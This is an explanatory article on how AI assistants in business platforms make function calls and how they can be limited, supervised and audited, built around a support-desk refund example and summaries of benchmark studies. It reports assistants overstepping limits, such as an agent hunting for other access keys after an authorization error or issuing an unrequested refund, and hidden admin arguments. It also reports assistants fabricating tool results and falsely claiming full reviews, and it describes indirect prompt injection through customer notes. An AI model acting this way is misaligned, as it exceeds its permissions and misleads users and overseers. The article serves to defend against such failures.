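# Limiting, supervising and auditing the function calls of AI assistants in software platforms

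## What happens when an assistant calls a platform function?

Many business platforms now include an assistant that answers questions about the platform's data in ordinary language. The assistant is built on a language model, a program trained to produce text. A support manager, for example, can ask it about refunds instead of building a report. The model holds none of the platform's records, so to get them it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. The host application, the ordinary software around the model, provides the functions, runs the calls and returns the results. Some functions only look up data, while others change records, pay out money or write to customers. Limiting the assistant means choosing which functions and data it can reach, and supervising it means checking what it does as it works. Auditing it means examining afterwards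 what it did and how often it was wrong.

### One question, two calls

Take a support-desk platform whose assistant has four functions:

| Function | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` | name | returns matching customer records |
| `list_refunds` | customer, first day, last day | returns the refunds paid in that period |
| `issue_refund` | order, amount | pays money back to the customer |
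| `send_message` | customer, text | emails the customer |

In November 2025 a manager asks: "How much did we refund to Northwind in October?" The host application sends the model the question, the current date and a tool schema for each function. A tool schema describes a function: its name, its purpose, its arguments and their types. The one for `list_refunds` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_refunds",
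  "description": "List refunds paid to one customer between two dates, inclusive.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_id": { "type": "string" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "First day, YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Last day, YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    "required": ["customer_id", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

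Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, explains that the model never receives the code behind the function, only this description and later the result. If `list_refunds` leaves out refunds that the bank has yet to settle and the description doesn't say so, the model has no way to find out. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the corresponding guide for the GPT models, recommends an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only the description.

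With the question and the schemas as input, the model writes a call in place of an answer:

```json
{ "id": "call_1", "name": "find_customer", "arguments": { "name": "Northwind" } }
```

The host application checks that the function exists and that the arguments fit the schema. Then it runs the lookup in the platform's database and labels the result with the identifier of the call:

```json
{ "call_id": "call_1",
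  "result": [ { "customer_id": "C-1042", "name": "Northwind Traders" } ] }
```

The identifier matters because a single reply from the model can contain several calls. Next the host application sends a new request with everything so far in it: the question, the call and the result. The customer number is now part of the model's context, meaning the text from which it works, and the model writes a second call. The result follows it here:

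```json
{ "id": "call_2", "name": "list_refunds",
  "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-1042", "from": "2025-10-01", "to": "2025-10-31" } }

{ "call_id": "call_2",
  "result": {
    "currency": "USD",
    "refunds": [
      { "date": "2025-10-03", "amount": 1200.00, "customer_note": "Damaged pallet" },
      { "date": "2025-10-17", "amount": 340.00,  "customer_note": "Late delivery" },
      { "date": "2025-10-29", "amount": 85.50,   "customer_note": "Charged twice" } ],
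    "more_pages": false } }
```

On the third request the model writes plain text with no call in it: "We refunded Northwind $1,625.50 in October, in three payments." That ends the loop, and the host application shows the sentence to the manager. The trace is the ordered record of the session's request, calls, results, approvals and answer. In this session the platform's software ran two functions, and the model added the three amounts itself.

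### The model proposes, the software executes

Anthropic's guide states, "The model never runs anything on its own," and OpenAI's guide tells developers that they are responsible for executing the call. If the assistant writes "I have refunded the order" without calling `issue_refund`, no money moves, and even when it makes the call, money moves only if the host application runs it. Before running the call, the host application can refuse it, correct an argument or hold it until a person has reviewed it.

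Application code can also supply a function's arguments so that the model doesn't have to. OpenAI gives the example of a refund where the application already knows the order from an earlier menu. It says developers should define `submit_refund` with no parameters and have their code supply the order number. The model can still call the function at the wrong time, but it can't select the wrong order.

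None of this works when somebody else runs the function. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the platform's code is usually notified of a call only after it has finished. A platform that wants to check every call beforehand has to run the functions itself.

### The Model Context Protocol

A platform's developers can connect the four functions directly to their own assistant. They can also publish them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering functions to language models. MCP originated at Anthropic in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A program called an MCP server exposes the functions, and the host application connects to each server through a separate client. The host sends a `tools/list` request to discover the functions and get their schemas, then calls a function by sending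 a `tools/call` request with its name and arguments. The server may be local or remote, and either the platform's owner or an outside developer may run it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host application responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, and says that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. At the support desk, a refund server receives a customer number, two dates and a credential. It can use the credential to check whether the caller may read those records, but it cannot check whether the manager's question required reading them, because it never receives the question. Only the host application has the information to judge both.

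The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so the protocol no longer links one request to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to link calls returns an identifier, for example for a half-finished refund, and the model passes it back as an argument. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on functions, warns server developers not to treat possession of such an identifier as permission. For authenticated callers, the server should check authorization on every call.

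The same page distinguishes two kinds of error. An unknown function name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model can seldom fix. A date in the wrong format, or a refund that breaks a business rule, produces an execution error, and the host application should pass the error message to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. A well-formed request for the wrong thing can succeed without producing either error. For example, if the model sends the customer ID `C-1043` instead of `C-1042`, the call still succeeds as long as customer `C-1043` exists, because both IDs are strings.

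### Functions that read and functions that change something

`find_customer` and `list_refunds` only read data, while `issue_refund` changes a bank balance and `send_message` changes a customer's inbox. MCP servers can label a function as read-only or not, destructive or merely additive, and safe or unsafe to repeat. Repeating an identical `list_refunds` call changes nothing, but repeating an identical `issue_refund` call may pay the customer twice. This can happen if the host application retries after a timeout, when the first call may already have gone through.

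The defaults are cautious, so a function without labels is assumed to make changes, possibly destructive ones. But the labels are only hints and don't restrict what a function does. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) point out on the protocol's blog that a server can declare a function read-only and delete files anyway. This is less of a problem for a platform that writes its own functions, because the same team writes the labels, though it can still get one wrong.

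*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 functions from public MCP servers and found that 51% only gather data, 13% analyse it and 36% act on something outside the model. When functions are weighted by downloads, the share that act rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, downloads measure installations rather than use, and 90% of them are for software development. The rise therefore describes developers trying out coding tools far better than it describes support desks, whose internal functions do not appear in public repositories.

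A read can also do harm, most simply through a wrong answer. If the assistant gives the manager October's refunds for a different Northwind, the manager may put the figure in a report or quote it to the customer. This error can be harder to notice than a mistaken refund because it changes no record and produces no error message, whereas a refund leaves a payment that the accounts department may notice.

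A read can also expose data. A call to `list_refunds` may return records that the person asking has no right to see, and once those records are in the model's context, they can appear in its answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) therefore separates the type of action from the sensitivity of the data. Looking up a bank record, for example, is a read of sensitive data. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of assistant actions, in which both reads of private data counted as overreach. Overreach here means that the assistant, without any attacker involved, reads or does more than the user's request called for.

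The risk of a read depends on which other functions are available in the session. The Model Context Protocol maintainers borrow the software developer Simon Willison's rule that data theft becomes possible when an assistant can access private data, reads text from untrusted people and can send information out. The support desk meets all three conditions. `list_refunds` returns private data, the `customer_note` field in its results contains text written by a customer, and `send_message` sends email. The same read would be much safer in a session without `send_message`.

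### Four causes of a bad action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from 2026, gives four reasons why an assistant might take a dangerous action. Claude Code edits files and runs commands for developers, so the incidents behind the list come from software work, where the assistant often has far wider access than a support desk would grant. The same causes apply to a support desk's assistant, but not at the same rates.

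One risk is overeager help, where the model understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, Claude Code hit an authorization error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access keys without asking anyone. In the milder support-desk example, the manager asks for October's total, and the assistant finds the note "Charged twice" among the results and issues another refund to put things right.

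An honest mistake is different because the model misjudges what the action will affect, for instance by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. The log also records a case in which a user wrote "cancel my job" and the assistant picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. On a platform with two customers called Northwind, an assistant could similarly confuse them and give the wrong total when asked about refunds.

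In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. On the support desk, the `customer_note` field would be an obvious place to hide them.

The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic published the account, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, although it tests for misalignment in every model it releases.

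The call alone often does not show which cause produced it. A request to refund order 8841 looks the same whether the model was overeager, confused or following a planted instruction, and Anthropic concludes that the defence in every case is to block the action. That holds for `issue_refund`, but blocking helps less with question answering, where the assistant may read the right refunds and add them up wrongly. A check that blocks bad calls would miss this error because every call was proper.

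All four causes also come from the model or an attacker's text, but the platform's owner can introduce faults too. Anthropic notes elsewhere that even a well-trained model can be exploited through a badly configured host application, a function that permits too much or an exposed environment. The owner directly controls these parts.

### Where a call can be limited or examined

Somebody can intervene at six points as the assistant handles the Northwind question. The first is the set of *functions offered*. The assistant needs only `find_customer` and `list_refunds` to answer, so the host application can leave the other two functions out of the request and reject any call that names them. OpenAI's interface has a setting that restricts the model to a subset of its functions. OpenAI's guide also suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of each turn to improve accuracy.

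The function runs under a *credential*, whose scope is the set of functions, data and actions it permits. A call outside that scope fails, whatever the model wrote. The Model Context Protocol lets a server list only the functions that the credential permits, so a caller without refund rights never receives the schema of `issue_refund`.

The *call* can be inspected before it runs. A policy check, which is a rule in code outside the model, can stop any refund above a fixed amount. An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse the action, and a model reviewer leaves that decision to a separate model. After the call runs, the host application can filter the *result* before it enters the context by removing fields, capping the number of rows or screening the customer's notes.

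The protocol requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs, but it only recommends that clients log calls and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. None of these measures covers the assistant's answer, which is the only part the manager reads. A platform has to add its own check, for example by computing the total in code and comparing it with the figure in the answer, or by showing the three refunds underneath.

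The *record* comes last and prevents nothing by itself. If the manager discovers in January that Northwind had a second account, the record shows whether `find_customer` returned only the first account, or returned both and the assistant dropped one.

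## How often does the assistant make the wrong call?

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 309 short requests. The models made every required call correctly on 67% to 86% of the requests. Success rates are much lower in tests where one call needs the result of another. Both kinds of test are artificial, so they show which requests are risky better than they predict the error rate on a particular platform. The kind of error matters as much as the rate, because ordinary software can detect only some wrong calls.

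### Five errors in a call

| Error | Example at the support desk | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A needed call not made | Asked about refunds to three customers, the model looks up only two | The total is too low, with no error message |
| The wrong function | Asked to tell Northwind that its refund is on the way, the model calls `issue_refund` instead of `send_message` | The customer may get paid twice |
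| A function that does not exist | The model calls `get_refund_total` | The host application rejects the call |
| A malformed argument | The model calls `list_refunds` without a last day | The host application rejects the call |
| A well-formed but invented argument | The model calls `list_refunds` for customer `C-NORTHWIND`, an identifier that no lookup returned | The call runs and finds nothing |

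An invented argument is the hardest of these to notice. Somebody reading the trace can find a missing lookup by counting the calls, and can recognise a wrong function by its name. But the invented `C-NORTHWIND` looks like a customer identifier. The database returns an empty list for it, just as it would for a real customer with no refunds, and the assistant tells the manager that Northwind received no refunds in October. If the invented identifier belongs to another customer, the database returns that customer's refunds instead.

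The table leaves out overreach and fabrication, two faults that can occur when the call is well made. Overreach is a matter of permissions, and fabrication is when the assistant reports a result that no function returned.

### The bonding station

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an invented identifier in an analytics assistant for factories. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and had twelve functions that took free-text arguments. The factory was simulated, so the correct answers were known.

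A user asked for trends in non-conformances, meaning recorded quality failures, at the bonding station. The model wrote a database query for station `BOND-1`, but the production line's six stations were coded `S1` to `S6`, and bonding was `S4`. The query was valid but returned no rows because no record mentioned `BOND-1`. The assistant took the empty result to mean that no failures had occurred and reported that quality at the station was excellent. In the simulated data, the bonding station had the highest rate of non-conformances on the line that week.

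Chethan then tested how often this happened in six simulated businesses, from aircraft parts to warehousing. There was one question for each of the twelve functions in each business, or 72 in all. The questions used the words a production manager would use, such as "bonding station", so the model had to turn the name into a code. The model answered every question both with free-text identifiers and with a schema that listed the valid codes and explained what each one stood for.

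With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43%. The invented ones included `TABLET-PRESS-1` at the pharmaceutical plant and `PICK-ZONE-A` at the warehouse. The rate of invention ranged from 33% in warehousing to 50% in pharmaceuticals and in food and drink. With the lists, the model invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

Chethan's figures for the remaining free-text calls conflict. The results table lists 27 valid queries with empty results in addition to the 31 inventions, but the discussion counts those 27 among the inventions. Both versions give only 14 correct results.

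The 43% should not be applied to other assistants, as Chethan also warns. It comes from a test of one model, run by a single author at Siemens to evaluate the author's own architecture. The free-text condition was also the weakest possible comparison, because the model had to supply a code and the schema listed no valid ones. The experiment shows how a missing identifier can lead to a confident but false report, but it does not measure how often a model would skip a lookup such as the support desk's `find_customer`, which provides the identifier.

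### Results on a maintained benchmark

Researchers have tested models for invented and impossible calls since at least 2024, when the ToolBeHonest benchmark appeared. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a maintained benchmark, gives a model a request and some function descriptions, then compares its calls with an answer key. Patel and colleagues at the consultancy PwC used a subset of BFCL's fourth version and counted an item as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments.

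With ordinary JSON calls, scores ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 81.9%, while GPT-5.6-Sol, from 2026, scored 72.2%. The margins of error were four to five points either way, so this gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

The wording of a request may also affect accuracy. The models averaged 86.1% on single-call requests written for the benchmark and 76.6% on those taken from real users. These groups had only 40 and 25 items, so the difference is uncertain, but a platform should expect lower scores on real users' requests.

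Some of the failures may be errors in the benchmark, since Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key may contain mistakes. They marked the calls by comparing text, which avoided a known weakness of marking BFCL with a language model as judge. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) report 20% disagreement between that judge and human reviewers. The functions in the test also just return their arguments, so a correct score shows only that the model wrote the right call, not what it would have done with the result.

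Patel and colleagues separately tested whether models miss calls when asked to do the same lookup on many items at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every call for up to 70 items, but in only 75% of the tests with 72 items and in none with 100. GPT-5.6-Sol still made all 100 calls, whereas the older GPT-5 became less reliable above 13 items. A manager who asks for the total refunds to 100 customers could therefore receive a total for fewer, even though every call in the trace is correct.

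### When one call needs another's result

Even in the Northwind question, the second call needs a customer number from the first, but the BFCL items don't test this kind of dependency. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that does, called FuncBenchGen. Each task gives the model a few known values, a set of functions and a target value to find. Every function turns one or more inputs into one output, and the model has to work out from the functions' descriptions what order to call them in. The functions have random names such as `func_yep`, so the model cannot have memorised the tasks. If the model supplies a wrong input, the function returns a wrong number without an error message.

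GPT-5, the best of the seven models, succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that needed five calls, 38.2% of those that needed ten and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. If each call had carried the same independent risk of failure, it would have succeeded on about 53% of the ten-call tasks and 28% of the twenty-call tasks, so the longer tasks were harder than a steady accumulation of errors would explain. The arrangement of the calls mattered too. On ten-call tasks, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when all the other functions fed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had between four and eight links.

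The types of error are more useful to a support desk than the success rates. Calls to nonexistent functions made up at most 2.4% of any model's errors, and calls with the wrong number of arguments at most 0.9%. Between 67% and 81% of the errors were attempts to use a value the model had not yet obtained, and almost all the others used a wrong value. At the support desk, the common error would be calling `list_refunds` before `find_customer` had returned the customer number. Megagon Labs' *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, the developers' own summary, attributes such failures to poor tracking of earlier values, even when the calls are valid in form.

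The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Meaningless function names also remove clues that a real platform would provide, and the Northwind question needs two calls, not twenty. For these reasons, the success rates probably overstate the risk at a support desk. The distribution of errors is more likely to apply there, since it matches the bonding station case, where the call was well formed but its value was invented.

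### Evidence from coding assistants

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software by running commands and editing files. They classed a tool call as hallucinated if it relied on a false assumption about its environment, such as that a missing file existed or that a package was installed when it wasn't. Software selected the candidates, and two of the researchers checked each one against the state of the project when the call was made.

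By this definition, 43.9% of the runs contained at least one hallucinated call, and 7.9% of all 120,801 calls were hallucinated. Four-fifths of the runs were failed attempts, and 46.6% of those contained a hallucinated call, compared with 32.3% of successful runs. A set with more successes would therefore have an overall share below 43.9%. The definition is also broad, counting a guess at a file's location even if the assistant was simply trying likely places.

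About 85% of the hallucinated calls concerned files or Python packages, which a support-desk assistant does not handle, so the rates are weak evidence about customer lookups. A missing file usually produces an error message, but an unknown customer number may produce an empty list, giving the assistant no reason to try again. When the coding assistant recovered, it typically needed three further steps. Even with error messages, it never retried successfully in 30.3% of the episodes the researchers traced.

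### Arguments that would widen access

An invented argument would be more serious if it removed a restriction. Suppose `list_refunds` accepts an argument named `all_customers` that its schema does not mention, perhaps because a developer added it for internal reports. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested whether models supply such arguments on their own. They described six functions to 16 models. Five had hidden arguments, such as `admin_bypass` for a database query, and they set tasks that called for these arguments. In half of the runs, they told the model to try its best even if the documented arguments were insufficient, and in the other half they prohibited undocumented arguments.

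A risky hidden argument appeared in six of the 768 test cases (0.78%), and 13 of the 16 models produced none. This figure probably understates how often the models supplied risky arguments, because a call counted only if it used one of the hidden names. A call that used `is_admin` instead of `admin_bypass` was not counted, though another platform might use `is_admin`. The functions were not connected to a live system, so no call gained any access.

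Alam and colleagues also report that in 66% of cases the model's text claimed or implied privileged access, for example that code would run outside its protected environment. This figure counts such statements regardless of what the call contained, so it measures how often the text was misleading, not how often the calls were dangerous.

### What each remedy stops

A *strict schema* stops malformed arguments, and a check of the function's name stops calls to functions that do not exist. Neither error is common in FuncBenchGen, but both checks take little work. The schema does have to be written carefully. The one shown earlier for `list_refunds` requires `from` to be a string, so "October" passes unless the schema also requires a date format. It also allows extra arguments. It is written in JSON Schema, where validation rejects an undocumented argument such as `all_customers` only if the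 developer sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. The function itself should also reject undocumented arguments, in case a call reaches it by another route.

Strict validation accepts `C-NORTHWIND` because it is a valid string. A *closed list of values* stops it, because the host application rejects anything outside the list. This is why Chethan expects the result of 0% to hold for other models. Lists suit refund reasons, currencies and ticket statuses, but not a hundred thousand customers. The largest group of stations in Chethan's experiment had 14 members. The model can still pick the wrong member of a list. The list should also include a "no match" option. Otherwise, if a user asks about a painting station and the factory has none, the model may choose the nearest match.

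The host application can look up a customer's identifier before using it. In Chethan's system, a call with `BOND-1` returns an error and the six valid codes, and the model then tries again with `S4`. Shan and colleagues built a similar check for coding assistants, which inspects files and packages before a call runs. On 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct. Its combined accuracy score implies that it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls, so its false-negative rate (the share of bad calls it let through) was about 28%. When the coding assistants received a warning, they corrected the call at least 95% of the time. A customer lookup should miss fewer bad calls, because it only has to check whether the customer number is in the database.

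Checking that a customer number exists is a weak test, however, because an invented number may belong to a real customer. A stronger rule accepts only customer numbers that `find_customer` has returned during the current session. This blocks invented numbers and calls made before the lookup. The host application can help the model follow the rule by repeating the known values with every result. When Maekawa and colleagues did this on five-call tasks with confusingly similar functions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, although two of the other models gained little or did slightly worse.

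*Fewer and better described functions* make a wrong choice less likely but cannot rule it out. How similar the functions are appears to matter more than how many there are. When Patel and colleagues padded the list to 128 with functions from unrelated fields, average accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, and some models improved. In FuncBenchGen, success fell severely when irrelevant functions handled the same types of value as the useful ones. In *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), misleading names and descriptions among similar functions reduced accuracy by roughly 40%, while typing errors and rewording reduced it by less than 5%. Most of the 21 models tested were small, so the effect may differ in size for the models that businesses buy. A support desk that already follows OpenAI's advice to offer fewer than 20 functions should still look for pairs such as `list_refunds`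 and `list_credits`, and merge them or state in each description when to use the other.

None of these remedies detects a call that the model never made. If a question covers many customers, the platform can offer one function that accepts the whole list and does the counting in code. It can also let the model write a short program that repeats the lookup. By writing such a program, Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 100 lookups in the test by Patel and colleagues. However, the platform then has to run code written by a model, which needs its own controls.

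The remaining error is a real identifier for the wrong customer. Suppose that `find_customer` returns two records:

```json
{ "result": [
    { "customer_id": "C-1042", "name": "Northwind Traders" },
    { "customer_id": "C-1043", "name": "Northwind Logistics" } ] }
```

The manager means Northwind Traders, but the model calls `list_refunds` with `C-1043`, the number for Northwind Logistics. The call passes the schema, and it also passes the stronger rule because the number came from a lookup in the same session. The database then returns accurate refund data for the wrong company.

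Only the manager can say which company the question was about, so the remedy is to ask. Whenever `find_customer` returns more than one record, the host application can show the names, let the manager choose, and put that customer's number into the next call, without relying on the model to do any of this. The manager has to click once for each ambiguous name. Asking does not help when the search returns a single, wrong record. For that case, the platform can print the customer's full name and number beside the total, where the manager has a chance to notice the mistake.

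## Can the answer be wrong when the call was right?

It can, because the model writes the answer and nothing in the loop forces it to use what the functions returned. The model may ignore a result, invent a value after a lookup that failed or found nothing, present part of a result as the whole, or report an action that never happened. Smaller errors are also more likely when results are long. *FAMA* (2026), a study of openly available models, lists miscounted items, wrong totals and data credited to the wrong record.

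### A lookup that fails or stops early

Take the manager's question about October again, and suppose that the model has the right Northwind and calls `list_refunds` with the right dates. The true total is $1,625.50 in three payments. This time the database responds too slowly, and the host application gives up waiting. If it passes on an error message, the model can tell the manager that the lookup timed out. But a developer may have written the function to return an empty list whenever something goes wrong:

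```json
{ "call_id": "call_2",
  "result": { "currency": "USD", "refunds": [], "more_pages": false } }
```

A customer with no refunds produces the same result. The sentence "We refunded Northwind nothing in October" then accurately reports a false result, and a better model would write the same sentence.

A page limit can lead to a different wrong figure. Suppose `list_refunds` returns at most two refunds per call. The model receives the payments of 3 and 17 October with `"more_pages": true`, and it should call the function again for the rest. If it adds up only those two, it reports $1,540.00, which is $85.50 too low.

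### When the function returns a good result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use a function's result when it contradicts what they may remember from training. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In the 750 tasks that require a call, a simulated function returns an unexpected value, such as a share price of $247.83 where the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 need no call, and any call there counts as Unnecessary-Tool-Use.

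Each response to the 750 tasks gets one of four labels: correct, Tool-Skip (no valid call), Result-Ignore (the answer does not reflect the returned data) or Output-Fabrication (the answer adds invented data). A rule-based program and two judge models vote on the label.

| Model | Correct | No valid call | Result ignored | Data invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
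| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Grok-4.3 scored highest of 19 models, at 86.33%, and most of its failures were missing calls. When it made the call, its answer did not match the result in about 2% of cases, compared with 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The prompt stated firmly that the returned value was the truth, so a weaker prompt might produce more errors. But a support desk has an advantage: its records are private, so the model has no remembered figure for Northwind's refunds. By the rule-based count, the median model ignored 12.2% of results in finance, where a model may remember old share prices, and 0.7% in cybersecurity.

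The Tool-Skip label also hides some fabrication. Two small models outside the ranking made no valid calls, yet several of their answers cited a function as the source of plausible values.

### Answers from calls that never ran

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often 13 models reported a function's result when no function had run. In these runs, Gurram's software was set to replace one argument of the first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. When a model made no call, the software had nothing to replace, so it cannot have caused the model to report a result.

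GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never fabricated a result in this way. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 11.0% of runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash in 38.5% and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B in 42.5%. These rates come from a fixed rule that missed about a third of the cases a judge model flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

Much of the fault lay in the host application. It had the models write their calls as plain text, and it treated any reply that contained a final answer as finished. In 469 runs of the commercial models, the application executed no call. In 462 of those, the model had written a call and a final answer in the same reply, and the application accepted the answer and dropped the call. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs this way, but in 93.5% with a native function-calling interface, which uses structured calls like those in the Northwind example.

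All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The flaw in the loop does not depend on the model's age. A host application should reject a final answer that arrives together with a call the application has not yet run.

### When the function returns nothing usable

Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, disturbed four stages of function use in seven models, from the function descriptions to the returned results, and found that disturbing the results did the most damage. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, examined what models tell the user when a function call fails.

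They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as the balance of a bank account or the stock of a product. Their software forced the model to call the one relevant function and then returned an unusable payload, meaning the data that comes back from a call. Every retry brought the same payload, so the model could never obtain the value. A judge model sorted the responses into four classes, which this table illustrates for an account balance that came back as `#Zx!!`:

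| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The service returned an unreadable value, so the balance is unavailable |
| Unfaithful refusal | The assistant is not allowed to see balances (the function exists to provide them) |
| Hedged answer | The balance appears to be `#Zx!!`, which may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is `#Zx!!` |

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and unfaithful refusals together as dishonest. Their main analysis covers the 688 questions that the function was designed to answer. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the returned value, and 14.1% of its responses were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on the payload:

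| What the function returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as `[REDACTED]` | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

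The model misreported none of the 172 failures that came with an error status, so a timeout in `list_refunds` is fairly harmless if the host application passes it on as a timeout. The 45.3% is less alarming because it counts repeating the payload as fabrication. Some of those answers may have read "The balance is [REDACTED]", which would be more likely to alert readers than to mislead them.

Sethi and colleagues ran the full set of tests on this model only. For three others, they report how much fabrication rose when an instruction to use the returned value was added to the prompt: 6.2 points for gpt-oss-120b, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The smaller models also had higher fabrication rates overall.

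They then compared several prompts on the same 688 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Order to use the returned value | 14.1% |
| No instruction about results | 10.2% |
| Order to use the value, plus an instruction to verify it | 6.5% |
| Instruction to verify, in place of the order | 4.5% |
| Order to use the value, plus a required status line | 0.9% |

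The status line had to come before the answer and read either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. With it, 92 responses improved and one got worse. Removing the instruction to use the value helped much less. Sethi and colleagues explain that the model still had to answer and had no approved way to finish without a value. The status line gives it a state to report instead. That may not be the whole explanation, since the added text also lists the kinds of unusable result and makes the model decide on a status before it answers.

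The line also worked in the prompts of three published frameworks for building assistants, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on subjects that were not used to choose the remedy. None of the nine frameworks checked included instructions for what the model should do when a function fails.

A host application can read the status line with a simple text search. Nearly all responses marked `FAILED` were honest reports, while almost half of those that omitted the line were fabrications, so a missing line should count as a failure. But every payload in the benchmark was unusable, so the results cannot show how often the line would make a model report failure when the data was good. A model of the same family labeled the responses, and the researchers checked its labels against one person's on 30 of them.

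### Part of a result presented as the whole

A truncated payload in that benchmark lacked the requested value, so the gap was visible. A first page of refunds is harder to recognise as incomplete because every entry on it is valid.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested how models respond to different signs that a search has left something out. In one task, a user asks to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match but the search shows only one, and the model should find out which is meant before cancelling. The table gives the share of runs in which the model went ahead, combined for 36 earlier models and as a range across three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra).

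| What the search revealed | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, with the limit stated only in the function's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models always opened the second record when the count in the result included it. They would probably also respond to `"more_pages": true`, though Zhao and colleagues tested decisions to act, not totals. The table also shows that a warning should appear in the result as well as in the function's description. An exact count works better than a vague note, because the vague note made the newest models hold back even when only one record existed.

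The host application can also remove data after the function has returned it. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) found that their own software had cut 3,827 of 11,189 results at a fixed length. One field in the cut results reached the model in 99.3% of calls, but another field later in the text reached it in 4.7%. Two of the seven agent frameworks they examined also cut results by position.

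Their assistant diagnosed faults in computer systems, so the frequency does not apply to support desks. In a controlled test, it still found the culprit in all 15 runs with truncated results, but it needed 28% more calls. It could reach the same answer another way. An assistant answering a manager's question about refunds may have no other way to find a missing payment that appears only in the deleted part of the list.

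In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) tested coding assistants and found that an item's position within the first portion of a long result hardly affected whether the model used it. Their test allowed only one reply, so it does not show how often an assistant would fetch the next portion.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that were small enough to fit in their context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the assistant left at least one file unread. Assistants claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the rest, while Grok-4.6 more often did not mention it. Assistants that falsely claimed a full review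 missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had read every file.

These figures apply best to requests such as "go through last month's complaints and list every damaged delivery", and less well to a question that needs two lookups. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to the refund list. An assistant raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user that a new search would show everything, but the search page still requested 100.

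### Actions reported as done

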